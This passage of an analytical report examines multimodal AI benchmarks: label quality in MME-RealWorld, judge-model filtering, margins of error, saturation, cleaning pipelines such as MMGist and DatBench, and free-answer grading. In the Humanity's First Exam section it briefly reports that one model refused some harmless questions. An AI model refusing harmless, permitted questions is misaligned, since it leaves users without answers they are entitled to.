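| Creating or editing images | 1.7 |
| Judging positions and layout | 1.3 |

These shares are approximate, because the published counts add up to fewer labels than there were conversations, even though Ye and colleagues say they counted up to two labels per conversation. But some differences from the benchmarks are too large for this discrepancy to explain. For example, reading text accounts for about a fifth of the labels but only 85 of SEED-Bench's 19,242 questions.

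Ye and colleagues then compared this demand with 253 existing benchmarks. They found that the benchmarks concentrate on perception and on reasoning towards a fixed answer, and seldom test whether a model can write text, code or data. MME, MMBench and MMStar fit this description, since a model only has to choose an answer. In MME's code questions, for example, the model sees a program and answers yes or no. MM-Vet is the exception, because some of its questions require a longer written reply.

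About 74% of the conversations required more than one capability, and the most common pair was knowledge and text generation. This supports MM-Vet's approach of testing skills in combination.

Usage is an imperfect guide to what a benchmark should contain. The sample leaves out business and school accounts, where people probably upload more documents and data. It also reflects what users believed a model could do in 2024, because few people keep asking for something that fails. A rare use can also matter more than a common one, since a wrong answer about a medical scan could do more harm than many wrong answers about holiday photographs.

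### Wider coverage costs precision

MMMU, released in 2023, widened coverage to 30 university subjects, with images that include charts, maps, sheet music and chemical structures. But *radio-llava* (2025), a paper on models for radio astronomy, points out that the images all come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. Exam pictures usually show only what a student needs, without the clutter of a photograph from a factory or a clinic.

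MMT-Bench widened task coverage with 162 subtasks. Ying and colleagues also drew a "task map" that places similar tasks close together and helps show which groups of tasks are unfamiliar to models.

Covering more topics leaves fewer questions for each one. MMT-Bench has about 193 questions per subtask, so a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of about 7 points. MMMU's commonly used validation set has 900 questions, or 30 per subject, which gives a margin of about 18 points. Such benchmarks can support a broad average, but they have too few questions per subject to show which model is best at medicine, for example.

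Filtering can then undo much of the breadth. Only 15.7% of the MMMU questions in Yuan and colleagues' pool survived their filters.

A specialised benchmark avoids this trade-off by covering one field in depth. MMBU has 78,000 questions on 458 medical topics. GMAI-MMBench, an earlier medical benchmark, already had 32 of MMBU's 35 image types, so MMBU improves on it more in topics and size than in kinds of image.

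### Is a narrow benchmark enough if scores move together?

The gaps in a benchmark of photographs would hardly matter if models that do well on photographs also do well on everything else, because the benchmark would still rank them correctly. MMGist seems to support this view. Yuan and colleagues ranked 27 models once with every question counted equally and once with every skill counted equally, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

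That is weaker support than it appears, because both averages include all seven skills and so were bound to agree closely. A better test is whether the ranking on one skill or domain predicts the ranking on another. The correlations below are calculated from the published scores, both for all the models in each study and for the ten with the best overall averages.

| Scores compared | All models | Best ten |
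|---|---|---|
| Visual perception and visual logic (MMGist, 2026) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Expert knowledge and spatial understanding (MMGist, 2026) | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Text in scenes and driving (MME-RealWorld, 2024) | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Across all the models, rankings on different tasks agree fairly well, because large recent models beat small ones at nearly everything. Among the best ten, agreement depends on which two tasks are compared. Perception scores still predict visual logic scores, but text-reading scores predict almost nothing about driving scores. Tasks within MMBench also overlapped less among strong models than among weak ones.

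Choosing models by their average score exaggerates the drop. A model that is poor at driving can only reach the top ten if it is good at something else, which creates a trade-off between the two scores even if none exists among models in general. Ten models is also a small sample. But buyers usually do choose between a handful of models that all have good averages.

A narrow benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it is risky to use it to choose among strong models for a job it does not cover. No one can know in advance which skills are correlated. Zhang and colleagues found the correlation between text reading and driving only because they had collected thousands of questions about both.

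## Did a large, hand-labelled benchmark solve these problems?

MME-RealWorld is large enough to give precise overall scores, and it covers kinds of images that older benchmarks lacked. However, its labels are in doubt in at least two of its five domains. In 2026, a judge model rejected almost half of its driving and surveillance questions, but only about 5% of those on scene text, diagrams and tables. No human is known to have checked these verdicts, and the judge probably rejected some good questions.

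Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark to fix three faults they saw in earlier ones: too few questions, labels written by models, and questions that were too easy.

### How did Zhang and colleagues build it?

Zhang and colleagues went through more than 300,000 images and kept 13,366. Then 25 annotators and 7 experts on multimodal models produced 29,429 questions in 43 subtasks. These totals include the smaller Chinese benchmark. The English one has 23,599 questions, according to the project page.

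| Domain | Candidate images | Images kept | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in everyday scenes | 150,259 | 3,293 | 6,240 |
| Diagrams and tables | Not stated | 2,570 | 5,933 |
| Driving | Over 40,000 | 2,715 | 4,994 |
| Satellite and aerial | Over 70,000 | 1,298 | 3,738 |
| Surveillance | Over 10,000 | 1,601 | 2,694 |

Every question has five options. Annotators wrote four of them, choosing wrong answers that appear elsewhere in the image or resemble the right one. In a sample question from Zhang and colleagues, these four options are phone numbers for a hotel, differing by only a few digits. The fifth option lets the model decline, usually by saying the image does not show the thing in question.

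The annotators had to follow three rules:

- A person must be able to find the answer in the image, unless the fifth option is correct.
- The object in question may fill at most a tenth of the image, so that nobody can spot the answer at a glance.
- At least two researchers must cross-check each annotation.

The paper's accounts of the individual domains don't fully match the third rule. For driving, satellite and surveillance images, they mention only one reviewer. The main text and the appendix also differ on who wrote the questions. For satellite images, the main text credits one researcher and the appendix credits 20 volunteers.

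Zhang and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed. They also do not report human accuracy on the finished questions, although they conclude that models fall well short of people.

According to the appendix, a researcher wrote the driving questions and answers by hand but based them on labels in existing driving datasets, so errors in those labels could have carried over.

### What did DatBench's filter remove?

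*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* applied DatBench's filter to four of the five domains, leaving out satellite images. GPT-5.2 judged only the questions that all 27 models had failed.

| Domain | Questions | Failed by all 27 models | Removed | Removed (% of all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 49.8 |
| Driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 43.9 |
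| Diagrams and tables | 5,933 | 577 | 307 | 5.2 |
| Text in everyday scenes | 6,240 | 478 | 311 | 5.0 |
| All four | 19,871 | 5,170 | 4,158 | 20.9 |

The paper's introduction gives a rate of 42.07% for driving, but its tables show that this is the pooled rate for three sets of spatial questions (driving, surveillance and RealWorldQA). The judge removed only 2.6% of the 764 RealWorldQA questions, which lowers the pooled rate.

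The judge could give more than one reason for a removal, so the rows below add up to more than 100%.

| Domain | Ambiguous (% of removed) | Wrong label (% of removed) | Resolution too low (% of removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 89 | 67 | 76 |
| Driving | 94 | 78 | 35 |
| Diagrams and tables | 25 | 52 | 51 |
| Text in everyday scenes | 45 | 74 | 32 |

Joshi and colleagues' counts suggest that ambiguity was the main reason for removing spatial questions. The judge cited it for about 92% of the removed spatial questions and low resolution for 50%, although the paper names low resolution as the main reason.

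The "wrong label" column probably overcounts wrong labels, because the judge was also instructed to use that flag for unreadable images and ambiguous questions. In driving, the judge marked at least 1,601 of the 2,198 removed questions as both ambiguous and wrong.

### How far can these removal rates be trusted?

#### Failure by every model may have been easy

Joshi and colleagues seem to have used circular evaluation here. In their breakdown of computing use, they report 32,753 samples for diagrams and tables, which equals five rotations of each of the 5,933 MME-RealWorld questions plus one sample for each of the 3,088 questions in AI2D, the other dataset in that group.

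They do not say whether the filter counted a model as failing a question if it got any of the five rotations wrong, but that rule would make a large difference. If 27 models guess independently and answer each question once, they will all fail only 0.24% of questions (0.8²⁷). If each must guess correctly five times in a row, they will all fail more than 99%.

The published scores suggest that the stricter rule applied. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 16.7% on the unfiltered spatial questions, 91% of which come from MME-RealWorld's driving and surveillance sets. It averaged about 31% on those two sets on Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard, where models answer each question once. Inconsistent answers from small models may therefore explain many of the failures shared by all 27 models. If so, the main evidence against the labels is the judge's assessments.

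#### The judge's instructions do not suit this benchmark

Besides rejecting labels when in doubt, the judge had to decide whether the stored answer was *strictly* correct, which is a higher standard than a multiple-choice question needs. One sample question from Zhang and colleagues asks for the total number of motors and cars in a surveillance image. The labelled answer is 133, and the other options are 26, 80 and 92. If the true count were 128, the label would be off by five, but 133 would still clearly be the best choice.

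Joshi and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in their paper. They kept MME-RealWorld's questions as multiple choice because exact counts in crowded scenes are ambiguous and the options show how precise an answer needs to be. They do not say whether the judge saw the options.

They also told the judge to reject questions about details that are not in the image. MME-RealWorld includes such questions on purpose, with the fifth option as the right answer. These make up at most 5% of the benchmark, so they can't explain most of the removals.

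#### Nobody has reported checking the verdicts

Joshi and colleagues report no human review of the judge's decisions. They also don't give the size of the images it received, which matters for targets this small. An object that fills a ten-thousandth of a 2000 by 1500 image is about 17 pixels wide, and halving the image's width would reduce the object to fewer than 9. A judge working from reduced images would therefore mark many questions as unreadable that are readable at full size. This could be one reason it cited low resolution for three quarters of the surveillance removals.

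There is no known reply from Zhang and colleagues, and no known corrected edition of the benchmark.

#### What the true rate might be

InternVL-2's results suggest that the judge rejected many usable surveillance questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this 2024 model chose the labelled answer on about 51% of all the surveillance questions. If the rejected half had no usable answer, the model could only have guessed there, matching the label 20% of the time, and would have needed about 83% on the other half to reach 51% overall. That seems unlikely for a small model that scored 35% on driving perception. More probably, it found the labelled option on many of the rejected questions by looking at the image.

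The problem would still be serious if the judge were wrong most of the time. Yuan and colleagues had people check questions from other benchmarks that every model had failed, and 27.8% were defective. At that rate, about 14% of the driving questions and 16% of the surveillance questions would be defective, not counting those with wrong labels that at least one model matched.

The differences between domains are stronger evidence than any single rejection rate. With the same instructions throughout, the judge rejected 86% of the driving and surveillance questions it reviewed, compared with 65% for scene text and 53% for diagrams and tables. Either the driving and surveillance labels are worse, or the judge reads those images less accurately. Only a human check could show how much each contributes.

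### Why are small targets and crowded scenes hard to label?

These questions are hard for annotators for the same reasons they are hard for models. Zhang and colleagues say that most of the questions are difficult even for people and that several annotators had to answer and double-check them. Some satellite images are as large as 139 MB, and the team found it hard to pick out particular objects in them.

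Counting errors become more likely as the number of objects grows. Suppose an annotator has a 1% chance of missing or double-counting each object. The count will be exactly right about 97% of the time for three people at a bus stop, but only 26% of the time for 133 vehicles (0.99¹³³). Annotators must also decide whether to count a van mostly hidden behind a bus or a car cut off by the edge of the picture, and two careful people may decide differently.

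Such errors may not change which option an annotator marks if the options are widely spaced, but not every question has widely spaced options. Another sample question asks how many aircraft are in a picture and offers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. An annotator who overlooks one of three aircraft would mark the wrong option.

Some driving questions are also uncertain because they ask about movement in a single still image. One asks whether a white SUV will turn left, turn right, go straight or stay still. Of the 4,994 driving questions, 1,637 ask how vehicles or pedestrians are moving and another 614 ask what they will do next. Together these make up 45% of the domain.

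The annotator may have known more than the picture shows. One source, DriveLM-nuScenes, links individual frames to driving behaviour and motion, so its labels could record what a car did even if the frame does not clearly show it. A judge that sees only the frame could reasonably call such a question ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues do not break down their removals by subtask, so it is unclear how many involved such questions.

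Text and tables can be difficult without being ambiguous. A phone number on a distant sign or a figure in a crowded financial table is hard to find, but anyone who zooms in can check the digits. These domains may also have been checked more carefully, since the appendix mentions three expert reviewers for each.

The first two annotation rules are therefore in tension. Smaller targets make a question harder, but also make people more likely to be unable to determine the answer from the image. This risk was especially high for driving, because the team focused its perception questions on objects that fill less than 1% of the image.

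Low scores are then hard to interpret, because either poor visual perception or bad labels could cause them. If the judge was right to remove every driving question it did, a model that answered all the valid questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score only about 65%. The best driving perception score on the project's leaderboard up to February 2025 was 45.8%, and part of the gap between that and 100% may be impossible to close.

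### A large total can hide small parts

With 23,599 English questions, the margin of error on an overall score is only about 0.6 points, but the questions are spread very unevenly across subtasks. Reading values from tables has 4,018 questions, which gives a margin of about 1.5 points for a model that gets half of them right. Several surveillance and driving subtasks have about 100 questions each, so their margins are close to 10 points.

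In the smallest, models predict where a person or vehicle in a surveillance image will go next. It has 98 questions, although Zhang and colleagues state a minimum of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18.4% on it and GPT-4o scored 13.3%, a gap of 5.1 points, or five questions. If the two models disagreed on 20% of the questions, the gap would have to be about 9 points to be statistically significant.

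Removing defective questions would widen these margins. If this subtask lost half its questions, as the surveillance domain did under DatBench's filter, the margin would grow to about 14 points. The lite edition, which has at most 50 questions per subtask, already has a margin of that size.

As in MME, questions that share an image add less information than the same number of questions about different images. The satellite domain has 3,738 questions but only 1,298 images, or almost three questions per image.

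## Are newer benchmarks better than older ones?

Benchmarks from 2024 are on average harder than those from 2022 and 2023, and models are less able to answer them without the image. There is little sign that their labels are more accurate, and models soon score well on them too. When MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU's university exam questions, came out in 2024, the best model scored 52%. By September 2026, the best models scored about 90%.

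### What did three revisions fix?

Revisions of the same benchmark are the cleanest comparison, because much of the content stays the same.

| Revision | Main changes | What improved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench 1.1 (April 2024) | Better quality control | Fewer defects and fewer blind-solvable items | Too easy for strong models |
| MM-Vet v2 (August 2024) | 299 new questions, some with several images | Size and coverage | Old labels and a single judge model |
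| MMMU-Pro (September 2024) | Blind filter, up to ten options, questions inside photographs | Less guessing and blind solving | Old labels, plus new options that might also be right |

MMBench's revision roughly halved the share of defective items and the share of questions that could be answered without the image. The human audit by Li, Li and colleagues implies that defective items fell from 9.1% to 5.3%. In the same study, the open model QwenVL-2.5 consistently answered 15.4% of the original questions without the image, but only 7.2% of the revised ones. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored even lower without the image, at 2.9%, though GPT-4 had helped to filter the questions. The share of items that were hard for models barely changed, from 15.7% to 17.2%.

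*MM-Vet v2* reduced the largest possible margin of error from 6.6 to 4.3 points. Its new questions also separated models that had scored similarly. Qwen-VL-Max trailed GPT-4V by 1.1 points on the original set and by 10.5 on the new one, largely because Qwen-VL-Max did badly on sequences of images. But the paper doesn't describe any new check of the labels on the 218 original questions.

For the new questions in *MM-Vet v2* that need long answers, GPT-4V drafted the gold labels and experts corrected and reworded them. This could have favoured GPT-4V, but there is no obvious sign that it did, since GPT-4V ranked third on the original questions and fifth on *MM-Vet v2*.

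*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) aimed to make MMMU harder to answer by guessing or without seeing the images. It gave the text of MMMU's questions to four open language models, ten times each, and dropped any question that at least three of the models answered correctly more than five times. It then sampled 60 of the remaining questions in each of 30 subjects, and experts removed 70 that had no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730.

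GPT-4o wrote extra wrong options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them twice. The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score from 64.7% to 54.0%. Fewer lucky guesses explain only about half of that drop, since GPT-4o would have scored about 59% if it had answered the same share of questions without guessing and picked at random on the rest. The other half may be because the new options made wrong answers harder to rule out, or because some of them are defensible answers.

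MMMU-Pro also has a version in which each question is a photo or screenshot, so a model must read the text from the picture. VILA-1.5-40B, an open model, scored 35.9% on the ordinary version and 14.1% on this one, close to the 12.4% expected from random choice. The overall MMMU-Pro score is the average of a model's scores on the two versions.

### A formula for how much a benchmark tells developers

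Li, Li and colleagues proposed a single measure for comparing benchmarks, which they presented at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in 2025. They call it information density:

information density ∝ (1 − fallacy) × difficulty × (1 − redundancy) × diversity

- Difficulty is the share of items that were hard for their three test models.
- Fallacy is the share of those hard items that their human panel found defective.
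- Redundancy is how often QwenVL-2.5 still answers correctly when either the image or the question text is missing.
- Diversity is the share of images and questions left after a program merges near-duplicates.

The last two are weighted averages in which the image counts for 75 to 90% and the text for the rest.

Of every 1,000 items in MMStar, about 546 are hard, and 472 of those are also sound. Subtracting 5.4% for redundancy leaves 447, and multiplying by the diversity of 0.827 leaves 369. MMStar's product is therefore 0.369, as if 369 of every 1,000 items gave useful information.

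| Benchmark | 1 − fallacy | Difficulty | 1 − redundancy | Diversity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.157 | 0.851 | 0.861 | 0.049 |
| MMBench 1.1 | 0.694 | 0.172 | 0.924 | 0.865 | 0.095 |
| MMStar | 0.865 | 0.546 | 0.946 | 0.827 | 0.369 |
| R-Bench (distorted images) | 0.664 | 0.382 | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.197 |
| HR-Bench (high-resolution images) | 0.631 | 0.380 | 0.887 | 0.205 | 0.044 |

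The formula comes from information theory, where a surprising result carries more information than an expected one. If researchers expect models to answer 90% of questions correctly, a right answer carries 0.15 bits of information and a wrong one 3.3 bits. Li, Li and colleagues therefore count only the wrong answers. This is a rough approximation, because right answers are common enough in this example to supply 29% of the total information.

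### Do the 19 benchmarks improve with time?

Li, Li and colleagues list 19 benchmarks by release date and conclude that the newer ones give developers more insight. They decline to rank them by overall density, because the best choice depends on what a developer wants to test. The products below are calculated from their published figures.

| Released | Product for each benchmark |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | A-OKVQA 0.04 |
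| May to July 2023 | SEED-Bench 0.14, MME 0.07, MMBench 1.0 0.05, POPE 0.01 |
| September to November 2023 | Q-Bench 0.21, SEED-Bench-2 0.06, HallusionBench 0.04 |
| March and April 2024 | MMStar 0.37, RealWorldQA 0.19, MMBench 1.1 0.10, SEED-Bench-2-Plus 0.09 |
| June 2024 | TaskMeAnything 0.24, A-Bench 0.20, MMMB 0.11 |
| August to October 2024 | MME-RealWorld 0.23, R-Bench 0.20, HR-Bench 0.04, NaturalBench 0.04 |

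The average product doubled, from 0.08 for benchmarks released in 2022 and 2023 to 0.16 for those released in 2024. But release date does not reliably predict an individual benchmark's product. The rank correlation between the two is 0.34, which could easily be due to chance with only 19 benchmarks, and the newest benchmark, NaturalBench, has one of the lowest products.

Average difficulty rose from 0.27 to 0.38 between the two periods, and average redundancy fell from 0.23 to 0.13, but labels showed no similar improvement. In the median benchmark, the panel found about 10% of all sampled items defective in both periods. MME-RealWorld had the highest figure, at 32%. This adds human evidence to the doubts about its labels, although the panel may also have struggled to see its tiny targets. The panel checked only hard items, so it examined more items from the newer benchmarks and had more chances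 to find faults in them.

#### Old benchmarks face models that came later

The three test models were current in early 2025. Developers had more than two years before then to improve on A-OKVQA, but only months for NaturalBench. The older benchmarks may look easy because models have since learned the tasks they test, or because their questions were in the training data. The comparison is useful for choosing a benchmark in 2025, but it is weaker evidence that teams had become better at writing questions.

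Better test models would lower the products again. If newer models solved 300 of MMStar's 472 sound, hard items per thousand, its product would fall from 0.37 to 0.13 even if the questions stayed the same. Redundancy depends on even fewer models. Li, Li and colleagues used only QwenVL-2.5's results because most of the other models refused to answer when information was missing.

#### Should the four terms be multiplied?

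Multiplying the fallacy and difficulty terms makes sense because the result is the share of items that are both hard and sound. Multiplying by the redundancy term as well makes less sense because it penalises the benchmark twice for the same items. If a model can answer an item without the image, it can usually answer it with the image too, so the difficulty term has already excluded that item.

A low value for one term can also dominate the product. R-Bench and HR-Bench score nearly the same on fallacy, difficulty and redundancy, yet R-Bench's product is more than four times as high because HR-Bench often has several questions about the same image, which lowers its diversity. The diversity term also depends on how similar two images must be before the program merges them, a threshold the paper does not state.

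Difficulty has the opposite problem, since the formula always gives a harder benchmark a higher score. A benchmark on which every model failed every item would get the maximum difficulty of 1 but could not distinguish between models. ZeroBench was close to that extreme when it came out in 2025.

Li, Li and colleagues checked their automatic measures against human ratings and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.94, which supports the separate measures of difficulty, redundancy and diversity. Whether a benchmark with a higher product helps developers more is untested.

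### When does a benchmark run out of questions that matter?

Yuan and colleagues call an item saturated when models across a wide range of ability consistently solve it. They set the threshold at an average accuracy above 90% across 12 models, so at least 87 of an item's 96 answers (eight per model) must be right. By this standard, 49.7% of the 23,250 items in their 18 source benchmarks were saturated. Such items add little information but still take GPU time to run. Running Qwen3.5-27B on the whole pool took 775 hours of GPU time.

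Most saturated items were also blind-solvable, meaning that models could answer them without the image. Yuan and colleagues removed blind-solvable items first, which eliminated about 6,600 of the saturated items, or 57%, and left 4,954 to remove afterwards.

The paper's full set of filters kept 15.7% of the items from MMMU and 96.0% of those from ZeroBench, the lowest and highest shares among the 18 sources. The paper attributes the range to differences in item quality, but it also reflects the purpose of each benchmark. ZeroBench was designed to be too hard for every model, so it had no saturated items to remove, while MMMU tests knowledge that language models have since acquired. Counting questions went out of date fastest, with CountBench losing 74.1% of the items that had survived the blind filter.

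### Where do scores stand in 2026?

MMMU-Pro has the most recent comparable results. On the leaderboard of an independent tester, Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), four models were within 1.6 points of each other on September 1:

| Model | MMMU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.08 |

Artificial Analysis, another tester, lists newer models at the same level on its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both at 89%. All these scores are above the 85.4% that Yue and colleagues estimate for the best human experts. They recalculated that figure from people's answers to the original MMMU, assuming that people would do equally well when the question was inside a photograph.

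The best scores in the September 2025 standings were 88.3 on MMBench, 82.1 on MMStar and 89.4 on MM-Vet. No comparable scores from late 2026 are known for these benchmarks.

Vals AI has archived its MMMU-Pro leaderboard. It is harder to tell which benchmarks developers still use. OpenAI's launch text for GPT-6 Astra emphasises computer use, research mathematics and cybersecurity, which suggests that image-question results are no longer a selling point. Companies may still run the older tests and publish the results further down in their announcements, and academic papers continue to use all four of the older benchmarks.

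### Why are the last few points unreadable?

If Vals AI used the 1,730 ordinary questions, Claude Fable 5.1 missed 162 of them. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, a plausible rate given the audits of other benchmarks, and the model answered those questions correctly. Then 87 of the 162 answers marked wrong would be correct. A later model that scored 93% might be better at the other 75 questions, or it might have learned some of the wrong labels, and the score alone would not show which.

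The top model leads second place by 0.76 points, or 13 questions. If the two models disagree on 8% of the questions, the lead would have to be about 1.3 points to be statistically significant. A few label errors that favor one model could create or hide the whole lead.

High scores limit how bad a benchmark's labels can be. The strict judge model used for DatBench rejected 24.3% of MMMU-Pro's questions. Claude Fable 5.1's answers differ from the labels on only 9.4% of questions, so it gave the labelled answer on at least three fifths of the rejected ones. Unless Claude had memorised those labels, it is likely that most of them were right and the judge was too strict.

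### Harder questions, or easy ones asked repeatedly?

One response to saturation is to write harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions at the limit of expert knowledge, some with images, and was meant to be the last broad academic test of its kind. Models scored very low at first, but by November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Questions this hard are also difficult to check, because few people can tell whether the gold label is right.

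*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its 544 questions, 316 of which include images, are meant to be easy for people. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. A year earlier, Li, Li and colleagues had recommended questions like these, which are common sense for people but difficult for models.

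The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants with small changes, such as different names or a new layout. A model answers every question six times. The main score estimates how often it would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

This rule is severe, because one wrong answer in 24 reduces the credit for the family from 1 to 1/3. If a model gets five of its six answers to one question right, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is 5/15, or 1/3.

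| Model | Single try (%) | All 16 right (%) | All 16 right, vision families only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 49.7 | 30.5 |

The top five models average 85.8% when they must be right every time. Claude Fable 5.1, which led the MMMU-Pro leaderboard, came fourteenth of 18. It refused some harmless questions, but it would have stayed fourteenth even if those refusals had counted as correct. The easy questions evidently reveal weaknesses in vision that a 90% score on university exams does not. Kelly and colleagues trace 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. Extra reasoning time raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by only 3.1 points on vision families, compared with 42.4 on mathematics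 and rule-following. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern on their benchmark.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading model, failed about 11 questions nearly every time and was almost perfectly consistent on the rest. This makes it doubtful that the gap between its best and worst performance is a lack of reliability, which is how Kelly and colleagues describe such gaps. A model that always fails 2.2% of questions, with those failures spread independently over the families, would complete about 91.5% of the families, close to Astra's 92.4%. Astra's result therefore depends on whether about a dozen gold labels are right.

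#### How were the labels checked?

The team kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which also selects for bad labels, so the labels needed careful checking. Each of the 315 original questions went to four people who had not worked on it, and they tried to solve it with pen and paper, usually in a minute or two. The team dropped the 64 questions that fewer than three of the four got right. A further audit, which also covered the variants and the grading, removed 115 of the remaining 251 families, almost half, for ambiguity, wrong answers or other faults.

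Nobody outside the team tried the variants, which make up three quarters of the final benchmark. This matters because different models tend to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few failed the other three questions. The team had judged that variant unambiguous, and the models may well share a weakness, but a wrong label would produce the same pattern.

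Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 examined a sample answer from every case where a model failed a question, and flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct. It did not examine answers Gemini had accepted, so the check could only find grading that was too strict.

Individual human solvers got 90.8% of the final original questions right, less than any of the top 12 models scored on a single try at the full set. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each of four questions right would get all four right 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on whole families, so we don't know whether anyone would match GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

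The benchmark is also small, with 136 families, so even the top model's score has a margin of error of 4.3 points. Most of its pictures came from Google's own Gemini models, so its coverage of real photographs is limited. The team published 112 questions and withheld the other 432 to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can check the labels of only about a fifth.

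## Is it better to clean old benchmarks or build new ones?

Cleaning is better when an old benchmark already covers the right images and tasks. One project from 2026 cut the number of questions by more than two thirds and another made evaluation 13 times faster, and both kept models in much the same order. But cleaning can't add missing domains or make leaked questions secret again, so those problems require new questions. The models used to filter questions can also influence which system ranks first.

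### Two cleaning pipelines

Yuan and colleagues assembled MMGist from 18 benchmarks in three stages:

| Stage | What it removes | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | | | 23,250 |
| Blind filter | Questions that five models usually answer correctly without the image | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Saturation filter | Questions that 12 models answer correctly over 90% of the time with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
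| Review for defects | Questions that judge models reject and people confirm as faulty | 1,569 | 7,262 |

Average scores fell by 20 points, which Yuan and colleagues take as evidence that the removed questions had inflated them. The fall alone doesn't show this, because removing questions that models answer correctly must lower their scores. The differences between skills are more informative, as the average fell from 72.9% to 40.3% for expert knowledge but only from 31.1% to 22.5% for visual logic. The large gap between the two had evidently depended on knowledge questions that were very easy or did not need the image.

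Qwen3.5-27B needed 775 GPU hours for the full pool of questions. If GPU time is proportional to the number of questions, it would need about 240 for MMGist. The actual reduction is probably smaller, since models tend to write longer answers to harder questions.

Building the set also took a lot of computing, because the blind and saturation filters required about 3.2 million answers, eight from each model on every question. Testing another model in the same way takes 186,000 answers on the full pool and 58,000 on MMGist. If every answer takes the same amount of computing, using MMGist saves as much as the filtering used after about 25 evaluations, not counting the human review.

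DatBench, the collection that *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* introduces, starts from 33 datasets and has four steps:

1. Turn multiple-choice questions into free-text questions where possible, and use circular evaluation for the rest.
2. Remove questions that models can answer without the image.
3. Have a judge model review the questions that all 27 test models failed, and remove those it considers defective.
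4. Select the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones.

The first three steps produce DatBench-Full, which Joshi and colleagues recommend for final reports. The fourth produces the smaller DatBench, for repeated tests during development. DatBench runs 13 times faster than the original datasets on average, and up to 50 times faster for some skills. The selection rule applies to each question separately, so it could pick several near-duplicates.

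The speed matters because evaluation now uses a lot of computing power. Joshi and colleagues cite a report that it took nearly 20% of the computing budget for the later training stages of OLMo 3, an open language model. Their own figures add up to 39 hours on an H100 processor for one run of Qwen3-VL-8B on all the original datasets. The "thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed 167 hours.

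### Does removing the answer options give a truer score?

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends having models answer in their own words and using a language model to compare each answer with the gold label. On multiple-choice questions, a model can use clues in the options to choose correctly without being able to produce the answer itself.

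Joshi and colleagues did this for AI2D, the set of science diagrams, and average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Guessing explains only a small part of the drop. If the models guessed at random among four options whenever they didn't know the answer, they would need to know about 70% of the answers to score 77.6%. The remaining fall of about 30 points, from 70% to 40.5%, must have other causes. The options may have helped models recall or work out the answer, some questions may be unclear without them, and the judge may have rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

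Experiments on video questions show how much grading can matter. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with and without answer options. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers it gave without options. In a separate test, a model matched each of those answers to the closest option.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice (%) | Free answer, Claude as judge (%) | Free answer, GPT as judge (%) | Free answer matched to an option (%) |
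|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 80.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 73.9 |
| NExT-QA | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| LVBench | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 74.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |

On EgoSchema, the same free answers scored 22.6% when a judge graded them and 73.9% when they were matched to the closest multiple-choice option. Most of them evidently resembled the right option more than the wrong ones, but not closely enough to be judged correct. The two judges' scores also differed by up to nine points. A large drop in score after switching to free answers is therefore weak evidence that models lack the skill being tested.

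Piercy and colleagues also tried a compromise called option-delayed replay, in which an AI agent searches the video without seeing the options and gets them only when it has to give its final answer. This keeps the options from guiding the search and needs no judge. Across three agents and six benchmarks, scores stayed within 3.4 points of those with the options visible from the start, so the options seem to help mainly with the final choice. A similar method would be easy to try with still images by asking for a free answer first and then showing the options.

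Some questions have to stay multiple choice, such as those in LogicVista, a set of visual puzzles whose options are pictures. Joshi and colleagues also kept MMBench in its original format because many of its questions are too vague without the options. Converting other questions to free-text answers takes care. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) turned the correct options from two datasets into free-text gold labels, each checked by hand.

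### When are new questions necessary?

Filtering existing benchmarks can't add kinds of questions they lack. MMGist's sources are mostly in English and have short, fixed answers, so it can't measure how well a model writes a description or handles Vietnamese.

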